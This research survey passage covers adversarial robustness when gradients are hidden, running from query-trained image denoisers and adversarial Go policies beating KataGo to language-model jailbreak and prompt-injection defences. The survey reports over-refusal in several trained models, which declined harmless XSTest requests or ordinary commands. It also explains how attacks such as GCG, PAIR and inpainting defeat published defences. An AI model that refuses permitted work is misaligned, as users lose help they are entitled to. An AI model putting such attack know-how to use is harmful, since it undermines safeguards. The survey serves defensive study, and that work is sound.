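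The white-box denoiser in the first row is also weaker than Salman and colleagues' denoiser for the same type of network, which reached 56%, 41% and 28% at the three radii. They chose the best noise level for each radius, while Zhang and colleagues used one level throughout. The query-trained defence therefore does not beat the best white-box denoiser. It scored higher than the denoiser trained on substitutes, which reached 45%, 20% and 15%, although the two groups did not test them side by side.

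The method also works for models that output images. Zhang and colleagues applied it to a network that reconstructs handwritten digits from incomplete measurements. Under a PGD attack of length 4, the network's typical pixel error was 0.596 without a defence, 0.330 with the query-trained defence and 0.329 with its white-box counterpart. The defence raised the error on unaltered inputs from 0.112 to 0.141.

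### Larger images

Compression becomes a problem when images contain more detail. On ten classes of ImageNet, the autoencoder compressed 150,528 colour values into 1,152 numbers. At radius 0.5, the white-box denoiser had a certified accuracy of 68.9%. Adding the autoencoder lowered this to 53.6% even with exact gradients, and estimating the gradients lowered it to 43.1%. Compression therefore caused more of the loss than the missing gradients did.

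*Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser*, by Verma, Subramanyam and colleagues (2023), changes the denoiser instead. Their denoiser has connections that carry fine detail past its compressed middle layers, and they report that it can learn from queries with or without an autoencoder. On STL-10, a set of 96 × 96 images, they report improvements of more than 20% over the corresponding earlier defences.

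*DeepZero* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) removed the autoencoder. Its general method for training networks without backpropagation measures slopes along a subset of coordinates that changes during training. On the ten ImageNet classes, it used the same 1,152 queries per gradient estimate and reached 61.8% at radius 0.5. Its clean accuracy was 86.0%, compared with 63.6% for the autoencoder version and 89.3% for the white-box denoiser.

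### Who could afford the training queries

Training on CIFAR10 took 600 passes over 50,000 images, with 193 queries per image in each pass. That is about 5.8 billion queries, which would cost $14 million at Clarifai's price. Zhang and colleagues ran the hidden model on their own hardware, where each pass took 29 minutes, compared with one minute using exact gradients. The method is therefore realistic for an auditor who can run a copy of the model without seeing its weights, but hardly for a customer who pays per query.

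Starting from a denoiser already trained to restore images reduced the query-based training to 200 passes, but lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 54.9% to 42.6%. This is slightly below the 45% that Salman and colleagues achieved with substitute models and no training queries.

The defender also needs unaltered scores during training. If the model's owner changed the scores to mislead attackers, the defender would be misled too. Certification would still work if the labels stayed the same, because it uses only labels.

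### Denoisers that never use the model's gradient

With a good enough denoiser, the defender does not need gradients through the hidden model. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a publicly available diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise, as the denoiser. It ran the model for a single step because the usual many-step process tends to invent details that were not in the original image.

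With a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR10, the diffusion model reached certified accuracies of 70.6%, 55.7% and 40.0% at the three radii, without any training on the classifier's answers. The query-trained defence reached 54.9%, 35.5% and 16.4%. The classifier may explain part of the difference, but the diffusion model also beat the earlier denoisers trained with exact gradients.

Certified accuracy rose to 76.7%, 63.8% and 49.5% when Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned the Wide-ResNet on denoised images, but a customer without access to the weights cannot do this. For ordinary photographs, such a customer would still do better to download a strong denoiser than to use billions of queries to train a weaker one. The case for query-based training is stronger for specialised data, such as medical scans, if no good denoiser exists.

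Later work has further reduced what the defender needs. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) adapts an image generator into a denoiser without training data, using a few reference images that the generator itself produces. But certification remains slow. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) lists heavy computation at inference and lower accuracy on ordinary inputs among the reasons few deployed services use certified defences, and predicts that developers will look for alternatives.

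A common alternative is to clean each input once and skip the vote, which removes the guarantee. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that these cleaning methods, called purifiers, tend to be sensitive to the same perturbations. An attacker can run PGD through a lightweight substitute purifier with three denoising steps, and the resulting examples also work against other purifiers. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers for AI agents that read web-shop pages as images. JPEG compression and added noise protected the agent from an attacker who did not know about them, but an adaptive attack removed most of that protection. A customer who skips the vote therefore depends on attackers not imitating the purifier.

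## Go programs: attackers without gradients against a defender who can retrain

In the cases so far, the attacker alters an input and the model returns an output. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 × 19 points, capture stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. They exchange hundreds of moves, and each side can train a neural network to choose its moves. A policy is a rule that picks a move in every position, and an adversarial policy is trained to exploit a particular opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such policies against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo's developer retrained it in response, and new adversarial policies then beat the retrained versions.

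### The game over policies

Let $\pi$ be the defender's policy, $\alpha$ the attacker's, and $W(\alpha, \pi)$ the probability that the attacker wins when the players draw colours at random. The defender's problem is

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\alpha}\; W(\alpha, \pi).$$

If the rules exclude draws, one colour always wins under perfect play, so two perfect players would each win half their games. Go therefore has a saddle point with value 1/2, but with about $10^{172}$ possible positions, nobody can compute it. The exploitability of a program is how far the best attacker gets above that value:

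$$\max_{\alpha} W(\alpha, \pi) - \tfrac12.$$

Every trained attacker gives a lower bound on it. The attacker trains against a fixed copy of the program and so moves second.

### What the attacker can and cannot compute

KataGo's network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. Before choosing a move, KataGo runs a tree search that explores possible continuations and evaluates them with the network. The amount of search is measured in visits, and more visits make the program stronger.

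The attacker can run the victim's network on any position and read the outputs, but it cannot see the weights or differentiate the network. Wang and colleagues call this grey-box access. It amounts to a score-based query attack with no limit on queries. Although KataGo's weights are public, the restriction lets the results apply to programs that people can run but not inspect.

Unlike the query attackers on image classifiers, this one never estimates the victim's gradient. It trains a network of its own by reinforcement learning, which means learning from the results of its own actions:

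1. The attacker plays games against a frozen copy of the victim.
2. Before each of its moves, it runs a tree search. The search uses the attacker's network for the attacker's moves and queries the victim's network to predict the replies.
3. It trains its own network by backpropagation to imitate the moves that the search favoured and to predict who wins.

With the usual 600 visits, the search queries the victim about 300 times per move. An attacker that makes 150 moves in a game would need about 45,000 queries, in addition to those it made during training.

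A new network loses every game against KataGo at full strength, so it cannot learn from the results which moves were better. The attacker therefore starts training against early versions of KataGo that do not search. Each time its win rate passes a threshold, it moves on to a stronger opponent, first through later versions and then through more search visits per move.

The defender can update all of KataGo's weights by gradient descent. But KataGo learns mainly from games against itself, using the same kind of imitation and prediction as the attacker, and it does not differentiate $W$ either. Each side has exact gradients for its own network but sees only the other's outputs or moves. The defender's main advantage is therefore that it can change the victim.

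This also makes it hard to measure how much the lack of gradients hinders the attacker. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) reports one relevant trial, in which the attacker's network started as a copy of the victim's. Its win rate in training stayed flat for 50 million steps, whereas other attackers had made clear progress by then. Having the weights did not help in that trial, though the attacker used them only as a starting point.

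### The original attack

The first attacker made KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule to KataGo that forbids premature passes, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They trained a second attacker against this patched version, and it found a deeper weakness. The attacker lures KataGo into surrounding a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring, and then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often recognises the danger only one move before the capture. A person in KataGo's position could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it first.

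With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet this attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. So KataGo's exploitability at that setting was at least about 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5. With 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics card). That was 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, or 10% by a later estimate.

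The attacker plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs. Its strategy also works against other programs, though less often. Without training against them, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

People can also use the strategy without help from a program. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones. By comparison, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's strongest professional, had a two-stone advantage when he became the first player to beat KataGo in an official game in July 2026.

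### Three defences and the attackers that followed

KataGo's developer first defended against the ring attack by training the program on it. From December 2022, 0.08% of training games started from hand-made positions in which the attack was already under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found more such positions.

Tseng and colleagues tested two other defences. One alternated retraining and attack for nine rounds. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the new victim.

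The other defence replaced the network's architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board locally, and this might explain why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues used self-play to train a vision transformer from scratch. It can relate distant parts of the board directly, and it reached roughly the level of top professionals.

The table shows how often attackers won before and after training against each victim. The last column gives the training added to an existing attacker, except in the first row, where the attacker was trained from scratch.

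| Victim | Earlier attacker's win rate | New attacker's win rate | Added training |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | – | 97% at 4,096 visits | 2,223 GPU-days |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% at 32 visits | 47% at 4,096 visits | 1,155 GPU-days |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 1,098 GPU-days |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 293 GPU-days |
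| KataGo after nine rounds | About 3% at 300 visits | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 1,005 GPU-days |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits | 409 GPU-days |

The May 2024 network gives the clearest comparison of how retraining works against a known attacker and a new one. KataGo's developer had added positions from the December attacker to the training data, and that attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%. A different attacker then won 75% of its games after a further 293 GPU-days of training.

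Most of the new attackers used variants of the ring, but one used a different method, which Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack. The victim gives away two stones in a position where it would normally capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo made this mistake even though its network has an input that marks moves forbidden by the rule. The attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but far fewer when KataGo searched more. After KataGo trained on positions from the attack, the attacker won none of 200 games.

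The attacker's 42% win rate in the table does not prove exploitability under the definition above, because a copy of the victim would win 50%. The result still reveals a flaw, because the victim loses through blunders that a human amateur would avoid, and the attacker searches only 600 visits per move against the victim's 65,536.

Two further attackers trained against the final victim without access to the earlier rounds. They won 81% and 91% of games when the victim used 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% when it used 4,096. The nine rounds therefore gave some protection when the victim searched a lot. They also weakened its ordinary play somewhat, as the final victim lost 66% of its games against the original KataGo.

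The original attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer without training against it, so convolutional networks are probably not the cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program only faces an opponent that chooses moves the same way it does.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) mixed convolutional and transformer layers in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. On positions from 24 games played by the original attacker, they report that the probability of a successful attack was 70.44% against a convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. However, they did not train a new attacker, and KataGo's retraining had also done well against old ones. Both of their networks learned from human games, so the convolutional network's 70.44% also suggests that self-play does not fully explain the vulnerability.

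### Why repeated retraining may not reach the min-max solution

If each side only responds to the other's latest policy, the process may never settle. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to rock is paper, the best response to paper is scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock. Two players who alternate best responses repeat this cycle forever, although the equilibrium is to choose each option with probability 1/3. Go has a similar cycle: the ring attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and amateurs beat the ring attacker.

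The double oracle algorithm avoids such circles by keeping every earlier policy. In each round it finds the equilibrium among the policies collected so far, then adds each side's best response to it. Starting from rock alone, it adds paper, then scissors, and then finds the equilibrium of the full game. In any finite game it eventually stops because it runs out of policies to add. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to neural networks trained as approximate best responses, and treats responding only to the latest opponent as a special case.

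Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that the algorithm can take exponentially long in two broad classes of games. For the class that includes Go, the proof assumes that the algorithm breaks ties between equally good choices in the worst way. It does not show that the algorithm takes exponentially long on Go itself.

The nine rounds of retraining were closer to double oracle than to rock-paper-scissors. The victim's training data still included games from every earlier round, and with at least 16 visits each victim usually beat all the earlier attackers. At best, then, the victim after round $n$ had solved

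$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\alpha \in \{\alpha_0, \dots, \alpha_{n-1}\}} W(\alpha, \pi).$$

The maximum covers only a finite list of attackers, which may not include the next attacker, trained after the victim is fixed. Low win rates for the listed attackers do not bound that attacker's win rate.

Such a process helps faster when the victim learns more from each attacker. Suppose a program has 1,000 separate weaknesses, any of which can lose a game. If each round removes only the weakness it encounters, 991 remain after nine rounds, and the next attacker's search is almost as easy as the first's. If each round removes half of the remaining weaknesses, about two are left after nine rounds. An attacker still needs only one of them but may take much longer to find it.

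Across the nine rounds, attackers from later rounds generally beat the earlier victims as well, so the weaknesses they used had probably been there all along. This suggests that retraining does not merely move the vulnerability around, "like squeezing a balloon", as a commenter proposed on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, a post by the researchers behind the original attack.

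### Too little training, or too few attackers?

The defences may have failed because they were too small, though there is little sign that more ordinary training would have helped. As the vision transformer became stronger during training, it also became more vulnerable to the original attacker. KataGo received about 18,000 GPU-days of training between its last network without attack positions and its May 2024 network, which an attacker beat using 293 GPU-days of training. But at most a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's games started from attack positions, so this is weaker evidence about what heavier adversarial training could do.

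The nine rounds used a much larger share, and more training against the same attacker soon stopped helping. In the first round, the victim's win rate levelled off after 14 of 61 GPU-days.

It is more plausible that there were too few attackers, or at least that they were too much alike. Each of the nine started from its predecessor, and all used rings. They varied the ring's size and position and the shape of the group inside it. A person would consider these differences minor and use the same defence against each variant, but what the victims learned about one did not carry over reliably to the next. The victims also faced no other kinds of attack, such as the gift attack.

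The attackers from rounds five, six and eight rarely won once the victim had 16 visits, which made their victims look robust. The ninth attacker later beat those victims too, so the earlier attackers had probably got stuck in training. An attacker's lack of progress is therefore poor evidence that the victim is robust. The original ring attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against heavy search.

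Tseng and colleagues think that training a Go program against a large enough collection of attacks might fully defend it. They ran out of computing power after nine rounds, so they could not test whether many more would have been enough. Over those rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days and training the victims took 282. Their proposals include ways to produce varied attackers with less computing power, and methods such as the one from 2017 that train against a population of policies.

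Their tests also did not include the larger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024. More recent evidence is anecdotal. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the former world champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat the strongest Go programs with deliberately chaotic play, even after giving them nine stones. The article mentions no test of a particular version.

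How the 18 to 1 ratio between attack and defence affects a defender depends on who trains the attackers. A defender who waits for each new attack and then retrains needs less compute, between 8 and 85 GPU-days a round in these experiments. KataGo's developer has roughly followed this policy, which is reasonable for a Go program because a lost game does little harm. Where the first successful attack does serious damage, the defender has to find attacks in advance and so must supply the compute for both attack and defence.

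## Language models: training on continuous perturbations against attackers who send text

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the model will read while working for someone else.

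In both cases the attacker has to choose text, and gradients are much less useful for choosing text than for choosing pixel values.

### Gradients and discrete inputs

An attacker can shift a pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, but can only replace a token with another token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible strings of 20 tokens, and even an attacker who has the weights has to search among them.

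The model first turns each token into a vector called its embedding. The loss is differentiable with respect to the embeddings, but a step along that gradient almost always ends at a vector that belongs to no token. The best-known white-box attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), therefore uses the gradient only to narrow down which replacement tokens to test, then tests them by running the model. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to optimise 20 tokens. That is 256,000 queries, two-thirds of the number allowed for an ImageNet photograph with ZOO, which has no exact gradients.

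Attackers of a hosted model usually see only its replies. They can run GCG on a model they have downloaded and hope the resulting prompt also works on the hosted one, or use another language model to write and revise prompts.

Unlike the attacker, the developer can differentiate the loss with respect to the embeddings and the activations (the vectors that the model's layers pass to one another). During training, the developer can perturb these vectors without having to make them correspond to any text.

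### Training on perturbed embeddings

R2D2, published in early 2024, trained a language model on prompts from GCG, which took a lot of computation. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturbed the embeddings instead. Let $x$ be a harmful request with embeddings $E(x)$, $h$ a harmful reply and $s$ a safe one. The simulated attacker looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful reply most likely:

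$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every token } i}\; \log p_\theta(h \mid E(x)+\delta).$$

The defender then solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(h \mid E(x)+\delta^*) - \log p_\theta(s \mid E(x)+\delta^*)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ord}}\big[\log p_\theta(r \mid q)\big],$$

where the last average runs over ordinary questions $q$ with good answers $r$. Without that term, the model may learn to refuse everything.

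Each training step works as it does for images, except that the simulated attacker perturbs embeddings instead of pixels. The attacker takes ten gradient steps to make the harmful reply more likely, keeping each token's perturbation within $\varepsilon$. The defender then updates the weights to reduce the full loss, which also covers a batch of ordinary questions.

The attacker and defender optimise slightly different functions. The attacker only tries to make the harmful reply more likely, while the defender tries to make that reply less likely and the refusal more likely. Danskin's theorem therefore supports holding $\delta^*$ fixed during the update for the first term of the loss but not for the second. Xhonneux and colleagues considered computing a separate perturbation for the refusal but left it for later work because it would take more computation.

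Each adversarial example takes 10 forward and 10 backward passes, compared with 2,565 forward and 5 backward for R2D2. The whole training run takes at least 299 times fewer passes than R2D2's. On one GPU, a weight update took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 seconds for R2D2, although R2D2's batches were four times as large.

The resulting models also resisted text attacks. PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded against Zephyr 7B 10% of the time after continuous training and 40% of the time after R2D2. Phi-3-mini, trained with a variant that needs no ordinary questions, resisted every attack that Xhonneux and colleagues tried. They used only 40 harmful requests, so the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

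R2D2's training requests were mostly commands, and the model also learned to refuse commands in general, including a request to tell a story. *MixAT* (2025) reports that R2D2 answered only 30% of harmless requests phrased as commands, while a model trained on continuous perturbations answered 97.5%.

### Perturbing the activations

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, moved the perturbation deeper into the model. Split the model into a first part $f_\theta$, which turns the prompt into activations, and a second part $g_\theta$, which turns activations into a reply. With $L$ as the loss for producing a given reply, the objective is

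$$\min_\theta\; \sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i^*),\, s_i\big), \qquad \delta_i^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\, h_i\big).$$

The hypothesis is that activations represent more abstract features than tokens do, so perturbing them better targets whatever in the model produces the unwanted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers at once, each with its own limit, and also perturbed the embeddings.

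On Llama 3 8B, GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9% and PAIR's from 8.9% to 3.3%, while the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. On Llama 2 7B, the method used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours, probably because GPUs can run R2D2's many forward passes in large batches.

Later tests found many more refusals. XSTest is a set of harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking how to kill a computer process. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied latent training to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. The share of these requests that the models answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4% for Llama and from 94.8% to 55.2% for Qwen. *MixAT* reports 63.6% for a published latent-trained Llama 3 8B and 84.4% for a retrained one, compared with 98.0% before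 this training.

The spread suggests that the result depends heavily on the training settings. The harmless requests in the original test may also have been easier. A model that refuses almost everything is very hard to jailbreak, so a low attack success rate means little unless the model still answers harmless requests.

### What a ball of embeddings covers

The bounding argument for images almost never carries over to text, because it requires every token of the attack prompt to have an embedding within $\varepsilon$ of the corresponding original one. Xhonneux and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding. Two perpendicular embeddings of average length are 1.41 times that length apart, or 14 to 28 times $\varepsilon$. Many attacks also add tokens, but the allowed perturbations don't change the length of the sequence.

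Training on perturbations in a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ can still help against text attacks. Suppose that, near the original request, the log-probability of the harmful reply changes linearly with one token's embedding, with gradient $g$. The worst perturbation raises it by $\varepsilon\|g\|$, so training pushes $\|g\|$ down. Replacing the token with one at distance $D$ raises it by at most $D\|g\|$, if the function stays linear that far out. For a replacement at distance 1.4, reducing $\|g\|$ from 10 to 1 would lower this bound from 14 to 1.4. A deep network is not linear over such distances, so the bound is not guaranteed to hold.

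Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attacks and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation was computed from only four models, all versions of Gemma.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, gave the first theoretical explanation. They study a simplified transformer that predicts a number from $N$ examples in its prompt, when the attacker can move $M$ of the examples by up to $\rho$ each. If the model trained on embedding perturbations of radius $\varepsilon$, its error under attack is at most of order

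$$\Big(1+\frac{M\rho^2}{N^2}\Big)\,\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4} + \text{a constant},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. For a given matrix the bound falls as $\varepsilon$ grows, even though the attack takes place in the input.

However, their formula for the trained model implies that, if the embedding matrix stays the same, the model's predictions shrink towards zero as $\varepsilon$ grows. An attacker cannot change the output of a model that always predicts zero, and that model's error is constant. The bound therefore does not distinguish a model that has learned to resist attacks from one that ignores its prompt.

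Experiments on real models show a similar problem. Continuous training cut GCG's success rate on Mistral 7B from 74.6% to 7.4%, but Mistral's win rate against an older OpenAI model, as scored by a judge model, fell from 91.0% to 15.8%. Qwen2.5 7B's win rate fell less, from 91.1% to 77.1%, but GCG still succeeded 20.6% of the time. Training took 13 to 17 minutes for models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

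Fu and Wang's remedy is a penalty that makes the singular values more equal. With it, Vicuna 7B's preference rate rose from 36.7% to 65.1%, and GCG's success rate rose from 12.6% to 16.4%. But they also gave the adversarial loss a fifth of its usual weight, and varying the penalty's strength made little difference, so the lower weight may explain much of the gain.

### Starting from different texts

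The embedding ball is small, so it matters where its centre is. The method in *MixAT* has another model rephrase each harmful request, then perturbs the embeddings of the rephrased version:

$$\{E(x')+\delta : x' \text{ rephrases } x,\; \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\}.$$

On Zephyr 7B, at least one of seven attacks succeeded on 15% of harmful requests, compared with about 70% after ordinary continuous training. The model also answered 74.0% of XSTest, compared with 50.8%. The rephrasings used in training came from one of the seven attacks.

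In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that training sets contain too few of the ways people could word a harmful request. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in a prompt to fit a given reply, to write 1,000 requests for each harmful behaviour. They kept the 16 most effective and ran continuous training on those. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. "Inpainting" is an attack that uses the same kind of generated requests.

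| Training | GCG success | Inpainting success | Any of five attacks | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 39% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Continuous | 4% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent | 9% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Generated requests only | 20% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Generated requests and continuous | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

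Hu and colleagues removed the limit $\varepsilon$ and restricted only the number of attack steps. The allowed set then contains every text of the same length, including many rewordings. The continuously trained model still complied with reworded requests 88% of the time, so enlarging the set doesn't help much if a few gradient steps explore only a small part of it.

Inpainting, the most successful attack on the continuously trained model, needs no gradients from it, while GCG uses the model's gradients and succeeded on 4% of requests. In tests of image classifiers, such a result would suggest that the gradient attack was failing. Here, the two attacks may also differ in success because they search different texts, with GCG adding tokens to a request and inpainting rewriting it.

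The combined method's 36% is a large improvement, but its training data came from the same method as the strongest attack in the test. A new kind of attack might succeed more often.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) adds a second maximisation, which shifts weight towards the adversarial examples with the highest loss, within a limit on how far the weights can depart from the original data. As in the ensemble attack on several classifiers, the player who sets these weights can see the losses directly.

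### Self-play without a gradient through the opponent

A developer can also give up on gradients for the attack and train a language model to write it. In Self-RedTeam, the method of Liu and colleagues, an attacker $\pi_A$ writes a prompt $a$, a defender $\pi_D$ writes a reply $b$, and a reward model gives the pair a score $r$ between −1 and 1. The defender wants a high score and the attacker a low one:

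$$\min_{\pi_A}\;\max_{\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(a,b)\big].$$

Each player learns by reinforcement learning. If a player with weights $\phi$ produces the text $t$ and receives the reward $R$, it follows an estimate of

$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(t)\big].$$

The gradient on the right involves only the player's own network, so backpropagation can compute it exactly. The opponent and the reward model affect it only through the number $R$. The developer holds all the weights, and in Self-RedTeam one network plays both roles. But the players exchange sampled text, and backpropagation cannot pass through the choice of a token. The attacker therefore learns from outcomes, much as the adversarial Go policies did.

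Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender gives a safe reply to every prompt, as judged by the reward model. They assume that a plain refusal always scores 0. If the defender's reply to some prompt scored below 0, the attacker would send only that prompt, and the defender would do better by refusing, so the two would not be at equilibrium.

The game they train on is somewhat different. The attacker rewrites both harmful and harmless requests, and the defender loses points for refusing a harmless one, so refusal no longer guarantees a score of 0. The attacker also earns points for keeping the original intent, so the game is not exactly zero-sum. Training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium either, since players who keep responding to each other can cycle through the same strategies. The theorem is better read as motivation for the method than as a guarantee about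 the trained models.

The table shows results for three sizes of Qwen2.5, before and after training. WildJailbreak is a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. X-Teaming uses other language models to plan and carry out an attack over several turns of conversation.

| Model | WildJailbreak success | PAIR success | X-Teaming success | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 88% → 62% | 87.2% → 89.0% |
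| 7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 88% → 80% | 94.8% → 96.0% |
| 14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 76% → 66% | 95.6% → 96.3% |

Self-play reduced attack success much less than continuous training did in its own tests, but the self-play models answered slightly more of the harmless requests than they did before the training. The 95% improvement reported in the abstract comes from harmful requests without any jailbreak, where Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful replies fell from 6.3% to 0.3%.

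Self-play, which trains a model against an opponent that adapts, made attacks less successful. With the same added data, WildJailbreak prompts succeeded 50.5% of the time against a 14B model trained on fixed attack prompts and 37.2% of the time against one trained with self-play. An attacker trained against a fixed defender also became repetitive, using a single tactic in 86.3% of its prompts, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. Generating fresh prompts made training take 44% to 48% longer, before adding data to preserve conversational quality.

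When one network plays both attacker and defender, their conflicting objectives update the same weights. *MAGIC* (2026) therefore uses a separate network for each. *ACEA* (2026) lists five methods, including these two, that train attacker and defender together by reinforcement learning.

### Defences under adaptive attack

Many tests of language-model defences replay a fixed list of old attack prompts. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, choosing among gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and human attackers. They allowed a large computing budget. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero.

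The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions, rose from 2% on a fixed benchmark to 96% under adaptive attack. Every attempted jailbreak succeeded against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to disrupt its own harmful outputs. Of four detectors that screen text for injections, the most resistant still let through 71% of attacks. Data Sentinel, a detector trained with a min-max objective against adaptive attackers, failed in every case. Training a defence with a min-max objective evidently helps little if the attacker used in training is weaker than the real one.

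The lack of gradients does not seem to have hindered these attackers much. Against RPO, a defence that adds an optimised instruction to the prompt, reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time and a gradient attack 96%. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. People did best, with more than 500 participants together succeeding in every one of a selected group of scenarios, while automated search succeeded in 69%.

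None of the 12 defences used continuous adversarial training or self-play. Nasr and colleagues note that in image classification, only training that optimises attacks within the training loop has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kind of attack it optimises. Continuous adversarial training optimises attacks on embeddings, while self-play optimises text attacks, which are closer to what attackers send.

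### Self-play in a production model

By July 2026 OpenAI was using self-play on a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe GPT-Red, an attacker trained mainly for prompt injection with about as much compute as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. Although OpenAI has the weights of every model involved, GPT-Red can query its target only a limited number of times. It sees the replies and often the token probabilities. Wallace and colleagues say that attacks that optimise individual tokens often need white-box access or many queries, and transfer poorly. So for text, unlike images, a model's owner can have good reason to simulate an attacker limited to queries.

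In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training the attacker against many defenders made it look for each one's particular weaknesses. This fits the suspicion that the Go defences failed because their attackers were too similar.

OpenAI then used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. In scenarios kept out of that training, GPT-Red's attacks on the new model succeeded less than 4% of the time. The model also resisted every attack in a human-written set from a 2025 competition. Across the hardest held-out groups of attacks and tasks, the share of attacks it resisted ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as far from solved.

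The 4% figure is stronger evidence than a replay of old prompts would be, because GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks. But GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and its weights were not updated against GPT-5.6. KataGo's retrained networks also did well against earlier attackers, but lost once someone trained a new attacker against them.
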